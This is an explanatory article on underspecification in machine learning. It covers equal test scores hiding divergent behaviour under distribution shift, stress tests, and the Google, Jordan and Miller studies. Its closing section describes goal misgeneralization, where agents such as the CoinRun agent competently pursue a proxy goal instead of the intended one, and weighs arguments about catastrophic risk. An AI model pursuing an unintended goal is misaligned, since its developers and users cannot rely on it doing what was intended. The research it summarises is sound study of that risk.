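# Underspecification in machine learning: why models with equal test scores can behave differently in use

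## What underspecification means in machine learning

In machine learning, a training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on a test but behave differently elsewhere. Developers usually choose a model by its test score, so they can end up with any of these models without knowing which. Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and 38 co-authors, most of them at Google, documented the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), a preprint with cases from computer vision, medicine, language processing and genomics. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published a version under the same title in 2022.

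### Training, testing and random seeds

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the function's outputs match known answers. Suppose a team wants a model that classifies photographs of moles as harmless or cancerous. The team collects labelled photographs and sets a random share aside. It trains the model on the rest using an optimizer, an algorithm that changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the errors. Then it scores the finished model on the photographs it set aside.

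This last step, the held-out test, detects a model that has merely memorised its training photographs. But because the team split the photographs at random, both portions come from the same distribution, with the same clinics, cameras and mix of patients. The test therefore does not cover distribution shift, where the data a model receives in use differs from its training data, for example because the pictures come from a new camera.

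Some choices in this procedure have no reasoning behind them. For example, a computer uses a number called the random seed to generate the parameters' starting values and the order of the photographs. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, classes the seed as an arbitrary choice, meaning one whose effect a developer can usually learn only after training. It contrasts arbitrary choices with intentional ones, which a developer makes knowing what they do, and conventional ones, such as adopting a network design because it is popular. The pipeline is the whole procedure: data, network design (the architecture), optimizer, seed and final check. A predictor is one trained model that the pipeline produces.

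### The definition

Write P for the distribution of the training data, which consists of inputs X with correct answers Y, and let the loss ℓ measure how bad a given answer is. The risk of a predictor f is its average loss on P:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(Y, f(X))]$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Developers see only samples from P, so they cannot compute the risk exactly and instead estimate it with a held-out test. D'Amour and colleagues write F for all the predictors that a model design can express, and F* for the near-optimal set, the predictors that the pipeline could return with practically equal, near-best risk. The pipeline is underspecified when F* contains predictors that behave differently outside P.

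Underspecification matters when the members of F* give different outputs on data that somebody will care about. Having many solutions is not a problem in itself, because different parameters can produce the same function. For example, swapping two units inside a neural network, along with their connections, changes the parameters but leaves the function exactly the same.

The held-out score cannot distinguish between the predictors in F*, because F* contains only predictors that tie on that score. A bigger test set from the same distribution would only measure the tie more precisely. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) makes the same point about a closely related set of near-optimal functions, which neither training nor held-out examples can tell apart if both come from the same distribution.

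When several possible models would have equal test scores, something else must determine which one training produces. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, list random starting values, data order and even hardware among the factors that can affect the outcome. They describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces.

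### An epidemic with two unknowns

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a standard model of epidemics, which divides a population into susceptible, infectious and removed people. It has two parameters. The transmission rate β is the number of people whom one infectious person would infect per day if everybody were susceptible, and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. With S and I for the susceptible and infectious shares of the population, infections change at the rate

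$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta S I - \frac{I}{D}$$

At the start, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Case counts from the first weeks therefore determine only this difference, which many pairs of β and D can produce.

The later course of the epidemic depends on a different combination, R0 = βD, the number of people whom a single case infects in a fully susceptible population. Infections peak when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R0, as Tverskoi, Gothard and Rempala (2026), in *Approximating Peak Prevalence in Multistage SIR Epidemics*, recall. Gog and Hollingsworth (2021), in *Epidemic interventions*, derive the height of the peak from the fact that S + I − (ln S)/R0 stays equal to 1 throughout the outbreak. Putting S = 1/R0 into that expression gives

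$$I_{\max} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln R_0}{R_0}$$

The values below are an invented illustration and do not come from the papers.

| β (per day) | D (days) | Early growth, β − 1/D | R0 | Share infectious at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | about 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 | 2 | about 15% |
| 0.15 | 20 | 0.1 | 3 | about 30% |

In every row, infections at first double about once a week. If a forecaster holds back some of the early days as a test, all three pairs will do equally well on it. Yet their forecasts of how many people are infectious at once, which is roughly what a hospital planner wants to know, differ by a factor of twenty.

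A program that fits β and D to the early counts will still return one pair. D'Amour and colleagues show that the pair depends on where the search began, so an arbitrary starting value determines the forecast. Choosing the right pair requires information that more early case counts cannot provide. If doctors measure how long patients stay infectious, they learn D and can then calculate β from the growth rate.

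### Two networks with the same test error

D'Amour and colleagues also examine whether this can happen in large networks trained on plenty of data, rather than only in a two-parameter model making a long extrapolation. They analyse a random-feature model, a simplified neural network whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so that training fits only the output layer. Two such networks, trained on the same data but with first layers drawn from different seeds, have nearly equal test errors. Someone who knows the first network's weights can then choose a small shift in the inputs that hurts that network as much as possible. Its error rises sharply, by an amount that depends on the size of the shift and the dimensions of the model. The second network's error barely changes, because its random weights are sensitive in other directions. The result shows that models with equal test error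 can diverge under a worst-case shift aimed at one of them, but experiments are needed to find out how often ordinary shifts have this effect.

### Structural failure, shortcuts and multiplicity

Many models fail in use for reasons unrelated to ties in test scores. Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how this ink affects a melanoma-detecting network approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 skin lesions, 107 of them harmless, with and without ink. The network mistook 17 of the harmless lesions for melanoma without ink and 58 with it. The researchers think the likely cause is that ink appeared mostly on the melanomas in the training images.

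If that is right, the failure is what D'Amour and colleagues call structural. Ink helped to predict melanoma in the training images and would have done so in any held-out sample of them, so the best score on that distribution required relying on ink. A new seed would not have helped. Identically trained models share a structural defect, whereas under underspecification they differ: one seed gives a model that responds to the irrelevant feature, another gives one that mostly ignores it, and the test scores match. (The ink study tested a single network, so it cannot show directly that retraining would have reproduced the fault.)

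Shortcut learning is a broader notion than either. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as a decision rule that works on held-out data from the training distribution but fails on data that differ from it systematically. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A model could succeed by using shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer indicated the answer. The term "shortcut" describes the rule a model learns, whatever the reason it learned it. It therefore covers both reliance on ink, which beat the intended rule on the training distribution, and reliance on location, which only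 tied with shape.

The concept closest to underspecification is predictive multiplicity, which *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines as the existence of nearly equally accurate models that give conflicting predictions. Leo Breiman had called the underlying situation the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event, and the set of near-best models is now called the "Rashomon set". Marx and colleagues measured the conflicts in COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Switching from the best model to one only 1% less accurate could change the prediction for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one near-best model would reverse the prediction.

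These conflicts occur on the data the models were fitted to, so the models' error rates limit how many there can be. When there are only two possible answers, two models can disagree about a case only if one of them is wrong about it. Marx and colleagues prove that if the best model has error rate R and another has error rate at most R + ε, they disagree on at most 2R + ε of the cases. Two models with 1% error each can therefore conflict on no more than 2% of the training data. This bound does not carry over to a different distribution, where the same two models may disagree on every case, so high accuracy limits predictive multiplicity but offers no comparable protection against underspecification.

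Ganesh and colleagues propose a definition that covers both. Two models exhibit multiplicity if they match on every performance measure used to select them but differ on some other measure of interest, such as robustness under a shift.

### What the data leave open and what the pipeline leaves open

A Rashomon set is usually defined as all the near-best models that a given design can express, whether or not training would ever reach them. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes this from an "empirical" Rashomon set, which contains the near-best models that particular training procedures actually reach. The two sets can differ greatly.

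Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) demonstrated underspecification experimentally in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. They generated images of simple objects in which colour, shape and scale always varied together, so each property alone predicted the label perfectly and the training data gave no reason to use one rather than another. They trained three quite different architectures, each ten times from different random starting values, and then tested the networks on images where the properties conflicted. The networks almost always favoured colour. In two of the architectures, accuracy for the other properties fell to one in three, the level of guessing. The third architecture also learned to use scale and shape a little.

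When Scimeca and colleagues trained networks of the same kind on images in which only shape predicted the label, the networks learned shape well. But the colour solutions took up far more of the space of possible parameter values, so an ordinary training run was much more likely to land on one. The researchers attribute this to colour being a simple rule. A learning procedure's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well is called its inductive bias, and in this experiment it almost entirely determined which solution training produced.

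So the data left the choice between colour and shape open, but the pipeline as a whole did not. If every seed yields the same unintended solution, only the data are underspecified in this respect. The same is true of the epidemic model if the program always starts its search from the same guess about D. Repeated runs would agree on the height of the peak, but their agreement would reflect the guess and provide no information about the disease.

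Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that the training data required the solution. It is also limited evidence about the pipeline, because even if ten out of ten runs agree, the result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a pipeline that produces a different solution about a quarter of the time. Models trained from different seeds may also treat colour the same way but differ in some behaviour that nobody measured.

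"Underspecification" can also refer to vague instructions given to a language model, where a similar problem arises. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested coding models on programming tasks whose descriptions left out details. On 50.3% to 73.0% of such tasks from one benchmark, depending on the model and the version of the benchmark, ten attempts by the same model produced programs that behaved indistinguishably. The study compared repeated attempts by one model rather than separately trained models, but here too, uniform output did not reveal that the task had more than one answer.

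This distinction affects how developers can fix a model. If the best score requires the wrong feature, as it probably did in the ink example, they have to change the data or the objective. If the data merely permit the wrong feature, changing the pipeline can be enough. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used the location shortcut in the star and moon task, because it applies the same detectors across the whole image. If models trained with different seeds behave differently, developers can train several and keep one that behaves as required, provided they have a test that shows the difference.

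### Stress tests

A stress test is designed to check a required behaviour that the held-out test does not. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds. One of these, the stratified test, divides the test data into groups and scores each separately. For example, a skin-image classifier trained with different random seeds might keep the same average accuracy while its accuracy on one skin type varies. This variation would not show in the average if few patients in the data had that skin type.

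A shifted test measures whether average performance holds up on data that differ from the training data in a stated way, such as blurred pictures or pictures from an unfamiliar camera. A contrastive test changes one aspect of an individual input and checks whether the output correctly changes or stays the same. For example, photographing the same mole with and without ink can point to the ink as the cause of an error, which a low score on another clinic's photographs could not do.

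A stress test can reveal a fault in a single predictor. To find out whether the pipeline is underspecified, D'Amour and colleagues train many predictors that differ only in the random seed and compare their scores. If the scores vary much more on the stress test than on the held-out test, the pipeline does not determine the behaviour that the stress test measures.

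## What the Google experiments found, and how later studies qualify them

D'Amour and colleagues applied this method to image classifiers, medical models, a language model and genetic risk scores. In a model that predicts kidney injury, they changed both the seed and the type of recurrent unit, the part of a network that carries information forward from earlier entries in a patient's record. Before running any stress test, they confirmed that the resulting predictors had practically equal held-out scores, because a developer could just keep the best one if the scores clearly differed.

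The Google researchers looked at how much the predictors' results varied on the stress tests, and at whether that variation was unpredictable and systematic. The variation is unpredictable if neither the held-out score nor another stress test shows which predictors will do well. It is systematic if the predictors rely on different features, rather than making scattered mistakes on different inputs.

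### The cases

These are the main results in the 2020 preprint:

| Task | Predictors | Stress test | Variation between predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs (ResNet-50) | 50 | Pixelated photographs | Standard deviation of 2.4 points, against 0.11 on the ordinary test |
| Classifying photographs (BiT, a larger network) | 30 | Corrupted photographs | Same pattern |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | 10 | Images from a camera type absent from training | Wider than held-out scores would suggest (p = 0.007) |
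| Recognising skin conditions | 10 | Accuracy for each skin type | Wider for type IV (p = 0.03) but not for type II (p = 0.29) |
| Rating how similar two sentences are (BERT) | 100 | Sentences about men, women and occupations | Correlation with real occupational statistics from 0.3 to 0.7 |

The photograph result is the clearest. The 50 networks averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test of ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, and their scores were so close that a developer would have had no reason to prefer any of them. On pixelated copies of the photographs, their scores spread more than twenty times as widely. If those scores followed a bell curve, the best of the 50 would beat the worst by about eleven points. Only some kinds of image corruption had so large an effect. D'Amour and Heller add that the BiT networks had first been trained on a separate collection of 300 million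 images and differed only in the seed of the final training stage, so even much more data had not removed the variation.

The medical evidence is much weaker for the skin models than for the eye-disease models. The eye-disease result has a p-value of 0.007, which means that a spread this wide would be rare if the seed mattered no more for the new camera than for familiar ones. In the skin result, a p-value of 0.03 is less convincing because when researchers compare several groups, one will quite often reach that level by luck. Trained laypeople also estimated the skin types from photographs, and D'Amour and Heller acknowledge that some labels may be wrong. Their summary claim that the seed caused similar variation in skin-type subgroups is stronger than these p-values justify. Both systems were research precursors to medical products.

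BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Developers first pretrain it on a large body of text, then train it further (fine-tune it) on a particular task. The team pretrained BERT five times from different seeds and fine-tuned each copy twenty times to rate the similarity of sentences. They then tested whether each model rated a sentence about, say, a nurse as closer to the same sentence about a woman or about a man, and compared the difference with the actual share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, which means that the occupational statistics account for between 9% and about half of the variation in a model's ratings. This is systematic variation in the sense above, because some models relied on the gender association much more than others that did the task equally well.

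The 15 kidney-injury models could use physiological signals, such as blood-test values, or operational ones, such as when the hospital ran the tests. Models with equal held-out scores relied on the two kinds to different degrees, so a change in hospital routine could affect some more than others.

A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The researchers built 1,000 such scores, each using a different selection from variants that people usually inherit together. A score's rank in one population barely predicted its rank in another, with a correlation of 0.135, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

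Performance on one stress test was also a poor predictor of performance on another. Among the ResNet-50 networks, a model could be above average on one kind of image corruption and below average on another. Choosing the network that is most accurate on blurred images may therefore not improve accuracy on pixelated ones.

### Is the variation only sampling noise?

A test set is a finite sample, so two equally good networks will make different mistakes and get slightly different scores. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, used very large numbers of training runs to examine whether changing the random seed has any effect beyond this.

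One experiment used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten categories. Jordan trained 60,000 networks that differed only in the random seed and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that scored highest on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. Their advantage on the first half therefore came almost entirely from chance success on those particular images, not from seeds that gave better networks overall.

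Jordan then worked out how much variation such luck produces. Suppose that a share εᵢ of the runs get image i wrong, and that a network's error on one image has no bearing on its errors on others. Across runs, the variance of the error rate on n test images is then

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

even though every network is equally accurate on the underlying distribution. Subtracting this quantity from the observed variance, with a small correction for the size of the test set, gives an estimate of the real differences between networks. For 1,000 ResNet-18 networks, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the estimates were:

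| Test images | True standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary test | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, collected again to match the original | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet, household objects in unusual positions | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 0.257 |

On the ordinary test, the observed standard deviation of the networks' scores was 0.118 points, so luck accounted for more than 90% of the variance. This supports the case for underspecification, which requires the networks to perform equally well on the training distribution. On drawings, their scores varied over seven times as much, and noise does not explain that variation.

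But the effect is small. Jordan calculates that it would take about 50 training runs to find two networks more than a point apart on drawings, and few developers would retrain a model that many times for such a small difference.

The same formula can be applied to the much larger variation on pixelated photographs. Because εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) is never more than a quarter, independent errors on ImageNet's 50,000 test images can produce a standard deviation of at most 0.22 percentage points. D'Amour and colleagues found 2.4, which is too large for sampling noise to explain. Sampling noise is a more serious concern for the medical results, which come from ten models each and smaller groups of patients. The seed's effect seems to depend a great deal on the shift, and Jordan could not say why variation appears under shift at all.

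Jordan's results also confirm that scores on different stress tests are only weakly correlated. Among these five sets of images, the only pair with a noticeable correlation was ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketches. A network's score on one of them accounted for only 14% of the variance in scores on the other, compared with less than 1% for every other pair.

Developers cannot solve the problem by finding a good seed and reusing it, because training is extremely sensitive to small changes. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Jordan trained pairs of networks from the same seed but multiplied a single weight in one of them by 1.001 at the start. After long training, the two disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained from different seeds. A fixed seed makes a run repeatable, but after even a slight change to the pipeline, a seed that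 worked well before is no more likely than any other to produce a good model.

### Do ordinary test scores predict performance elsewhere?

Another objection is that seeds cause real but minor variation, because models with better held-out scores usually do better on shifted data too. The main evidence is in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), for which Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on the training distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one, using a probit scale, which stretches the distances near 0% and 100%.

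On many pairs of datasets, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. R², the share of the variance that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2 and 0.984 for 162 satellite-image models tested on pictures from later years. The models usually lost accuracy under the shift, by an amount that could be predicted from their original scores.

Jordan compared scores on the same two sets, ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, and found an R² below 0.01. This is compatible with the result from Miller and colleagues because they compared weak models with strong ones, whereas all of Jordan's networks scored close to 71%. Similarly, height helps predict weight among adults in general, but not among people who are all 170 centimetres tall.

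Even when a line fits very well, models with the same held-out accuracy can differ under shift by amounts that matter. As an invented example that ignores the probit scale, suppose that the shifted accuracies of a varied collection of models have a standard deviation of 15 points, and that held-out accuracy accounts for 99% of the variance. The remaining 1% corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.5 points among models with the same held-out score. A developer should use the line to choose between a weak model and a strong one, but can't use it to choose between two equally strong ones.

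Miller and colleagues also analyse a simple case that shows when the spread around the line will be small. Two classes of inputs scatter around opposite averages μ and −μ with standard deviation σ, and a linear classifier with weights θ separates them. The shift multiplies the averages by α and the scatter by γ, and then moves the averages a distance β in opposite directions along a line Δ. Writing Φ⁻¹ for the probit scale, the accuracies before and after the shift satisfy

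$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{after}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{before}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cos(\theta,\Delta)$$

The first term on the right gives the straight line. Two classifiers with equal accuracy before the shift can differ afterwards only through the second term, which depends on the angle between a classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. In many dimensions, a randomly chosen direction is almost perpendicular to any given set of weights. With 100,000 dimensions, as in Miller and colleagues' simulation, the cosine of this angle is typically about 0.003, so every classifier falls almost exactly on the line.

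If someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction of the shift, the second term can be large, and the linear relationship no longer holds. The same mechanism was at work in the random-feature networks described earlier, where a shift aimed at one network barely affected another. With real data, the outcome therefore depends largely on whether the shift happens to involve features that equally accurate models use differently.

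Models with equal test scores do appear to behave differently on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals used to test whether models can detect breast cancer that has spread. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced this range considerably but didn't eliminate it.

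Seeds do not explain the whole range, because the comparison included different types of model and their results still varied after the researchers averaged ten runs of each. But seeds alone can have a large effect on this task. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, report that when the dataset's creators trained one network design from ten seeds, its accuracy at hospitals outside the training set varied widely.

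### When better test scores go with worse performance

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, question whether studies of this kind compared the right models. They took ten networks with different seeds and retrained the last layer of each, using ten further seeds and between one and ten passes through the Camelyon17 data, to produce 1,000 models. For nearly every network, the versions that were slightly more accurate at the hospitals used in training were less accurate at the new one.

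The usual way of comparing models would have hidden these downward slopes. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the slopes disappeared. The points instead formed a vertical line, which is how underspecification appears on such a plot, because the models had nearly the same accuracy at the familiar hospitals but very different accuracy at the new one.

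A downward slope instead indicates what they call misspecification. This resembles the structural failure described earlier, in that part of the score on the training distribution comes from features that mislead on other distributions. Choosing the model with the highest score then selects a worse model for the new data.

Teney and colleagues found downward slopes, to different extents, on four of five further datasets. This refutes the idea that better held-out scores always bring better performance under shift, but it does not show how often the reverse happens. On Camelyon17, accuracies at the familiar hospitals covered a narrow range, and the downward slope became obvious only when the researchers added models trained to differ from one another. Some of those models also formed an upward slope alongside the downward one. The proposed explanation is consistent with Miller and colleagues'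 lines, because it holds that mild shifts produce upward slopes and severe ones can produce downward slopes.

An experiment with deliberately varied models also shows that changing the seed can miss much of the near-optimal set. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad froze a network trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the classifier on top. Different seeds gave almost identical results. When they added a penalty that pushed the classifiers to rely on different features, accuracy at the new hospitals varied widely, both above and below the original level.

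Some of those classifiers were considerably better than the original, but finding them required labelled images from the new hospital. Fewer than 1,000 were enough, since accuracy on that sample had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the hospital's full set. However, the best classifier for one unfamiliar hospital was typically not the best for another.

### Evidence from language models

In their BERT experiment, D'Amour and colleagues repeated the pretraining as well as the fine-tuning, which is unusual. Most people who adapt a language model start from a single pretrained copy, so they never see how a different pretraining seed would have changed the model.

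Fine-tuning alone can produce large differences. Teney and colleagues cite a study by McCoy and others that found the same pattern in text as in the image experiments. BERT models fine-tuned from different seeds scored similarly on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, but very differently on HANS. HANS poses the same kind of question with sentences on which common shortcuts fail, such as assuming that two sentences with the same words must agree.

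But not all variation between fine-tuned models is underspecification. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. On the ordinary test distribution, the true standard deviation between runs was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger. Some runs of the larger version were therefore better than others, and a developer could find them with a held-out test. If the larger model's scores also varied on a stress test, part of the reason could be that some runs had trained badly, which is why the protocol requires equal held-out scores first.

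BERT is far smaller than current language models, which also go through further stages of training that BERT did not. The BERT results show that the effect can occur in language models, but they are a poor guide to how large it is in current ones.

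## The argument from underspecification to unintended goals

The Google experiments tested models that classify, score or predict. Some researchers apply the same reasoning to systems that act. If equal test scores leave open which features a classifier uses, good behaviour in training may leave open which goal a system has learned. The argument runs as follows:

1. A system's behaviour in training fits several different goals.
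2. Those goals call for different behaviour in new situations.
3. Nothing in training favours the goal that the developers intended.
4. So the system will probably pursue an unintended goal.

The Google results support the first two steps only by analogy. They show that models with equal test scores can rely on different features and lose different amounts of accuracy on unfamiliar data. But the argument predicts a model that does some other task well, and a network that misreads a pixelated photograph is just making mistakes. The results also provide no evidence that training is neutral between goals.

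### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure that the argument is about. A model misgeneralizes its goal if, in a new setting, it still has the abilities needed for the intended goal but its behaviour fits some other goal. The paper provisionally counts a model as having an ability if a little extra training or a suitable prompt would make it perform the task well. The feedback during training must also have been correct. If developers reward the wrong thing by mistake, the problem is called specification gaming. The definition concerns only behaviour, so the model need not represent a goal internally or want anything.

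In one of their examples, an agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a bot that knew the order often accompanied the agent, which learned to follow it. The researchers then substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too. It still navigated skilfully, but it collected penalties that it could observe and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. This does not count as goal misgeneralization, because the agent had lost ability.

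Shah and colleagues found the sphere example in an agent that others had built for a different purpose. They designed many of their other examples to produce the effect, and they acknowledge that these examples give little information about how common it is.

### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and pits. Koch, Langosco and colleagues reported it in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and published a revised version a year later as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels using reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The agent always started at the left and earned a reward only for getting the coin, which always lay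 at the far right. Going for the coin and going to the end of the level therefore earned the same reward.

The researchers then placed the coin at random in each level. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

An agent that runs right will reach many coins by accident, so its score should be compared with a baseline. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and pits. (Armstrong and one of his four co-authors work for Aligned AI, a company whose method reached 71.70% after a person chose between two candidate goals.) Shah and colleagues ran a more direct check by making the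 coin invisible. Their agents earned almost the same rewards as before, so seeing the coin had hardly affected what they did.

Koch and colleagues also looked at a second output of the network, which estimates future reward and guides training. A coin made no discernible difference to this estimate, which was highest near the wall at the end of the level. When they let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases, even though the estimate peaked just before the wall. One part of the network had learned something like "move right" and another something like "reach the wall". In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin. "Go to the end" is thus a useful summary of the agent's behaviour, but there is little sign that the agent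 plans to get there.

A human who saw only the training levels could not have known that the coin mattered either. Koch and colleagues accept that expecting the agent to work this out may seem unreasonable, and say that this is exactly what makes the problem hard.

A little variation in the coin's position during training largely removed the failure. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels, and even 2% made the agent ignore the coin much less often. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found it wherever it was placed. Both teams knew which feature to vary, but Shah and colleagues point out that developers of a more general system would have to anticipate every relevant feature that stayed fixed in training, such as the absence of a pandemic.

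### Do different seeds produce different goals?

The CoinRun agents seem to have learned the same proxy regardless of the seed. Shah and colleagues report averages over ten seeds, and hiding the coin did not noticeably lower the average, as it would have if several of the agents had learned to seek the coin. So although the training data did not determine which goal the agents would learn, the pipeline as a whole apparently did, and it produced the wrong one. Retraining with a new seed would probably not have helped.

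Other training pipelines also leave the goal underspecified. In one of Koch and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and it almost always went to the star. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents, differing only in the seed, to reach a yellow line in a simplified maze. Offered a red line and a yellow gem, most agents chose the gem, which suggests a preference for colour. But when the line was green, many of the same agents chose the line while others still chose the gem. Both groups reached their chosen objects efficiently.

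The network receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green. An agent could therefore find the yellow line through either channel, and the seed seems to have determined which one it used. The channel explains much of the behaviour, but not all of it. In a second set of 100 agents, trained on plain black backgrounds, the choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variance in the choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

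Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully competent. With only ten training runs, the researchers would almost certainly have missed it. These experiments are the closest counterpart to the Google results, because agents from one pipeline performed equally well in training and then competently pursued different objects. However, the experiments used tiny mazes with pure colours, and the researchers warn that richer environments might give different results.

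### When the intended goal is only slightly better

In CoinRun the two goals tied exactly. Real training data will usually contain some situations that separate them, and Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out how many are needed. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can cost reward, and scale the rewards so that an agent can earn between 0 and 1 per level. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on these. Suppose that in deployment such levels make up a larger share β, and that the agent loses more than C on each. Its average losses, compared with the best possible agent, are then

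$$\text{training loss} \le \alpha, \qquad \text{deployment loss} > \beta C$$

Training only finds an agent within some small distance ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, the proxy-seeking agent is in this near-optimal set, so a few revealing examples may not be enough to rule it out.

Their experiments fit this. A simulated mouse was trained to find cheese that usually lay in one corner of a maze. With standard training, it kept heading for the corner unless at least about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, it was enough for about 1% of levels to have the cheese off the dish. The 2% that made such a difference in CoinRun therefore doesn't apply to every task.

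Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a remedy based on regret, the gap between an agent's score on a level and the best possible score there. Their method trains the agent more often on the levels with the highest regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, these are the levels with the cheese away from the corner. With every version of the method, the agent learned the right goal in the corner maze when only 1% of the levels had the cheese away from the corner. The strongest version, which had access to the best possible score for each level, worked when the share was as low as one in 100,000. But the remedy requires developers to produce situations that distinguish the goals and to reward the right behaviour in them, which is much harder when nobody knows what the unintended goal might be.

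### Does training favour the intended goal?

The coin experiment remains the standard illustration of goal misgeneralization, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain the concept. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) draws the stronger conclusion that such failures are "not unlikely" because deployment inevitably differs from training. That conclusion requires the third premise. The experiment shows that correct rewards do not guarantee the intended goal, but the probability of failure depends on which goals training tends to produce among those that fit the rewards.

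Shah and colleagues say their account shows that both outcomes are possible but does not predict which will occur. They expect inductive biases to make one much more likely in practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem also establishes only a possibility. Rohin Shah, who led the 2022 paper, thinks there is no compelling argument that bad goals are the default.

The premise that training favours nothing is, taken literally, false in most of these experiments. In CoinRun, for instance, training strongly favoured running right. The more important question is whether training favours the behaviour the developers intended, and the results of small experiments are inconsistent. Koch and colleagues' maze agent followed colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a given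 colour and shape, most of them on two different objects in succession. They found that shape usually mattered more.

Brown and Young's agents had orderly preferences. The researchers tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and gave every object a score. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the result significantly. These findings suggest that researchers may learn to predict which goals a training pipeline produces, but they do not show that those goals will be the intended ones.

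### The counting argument

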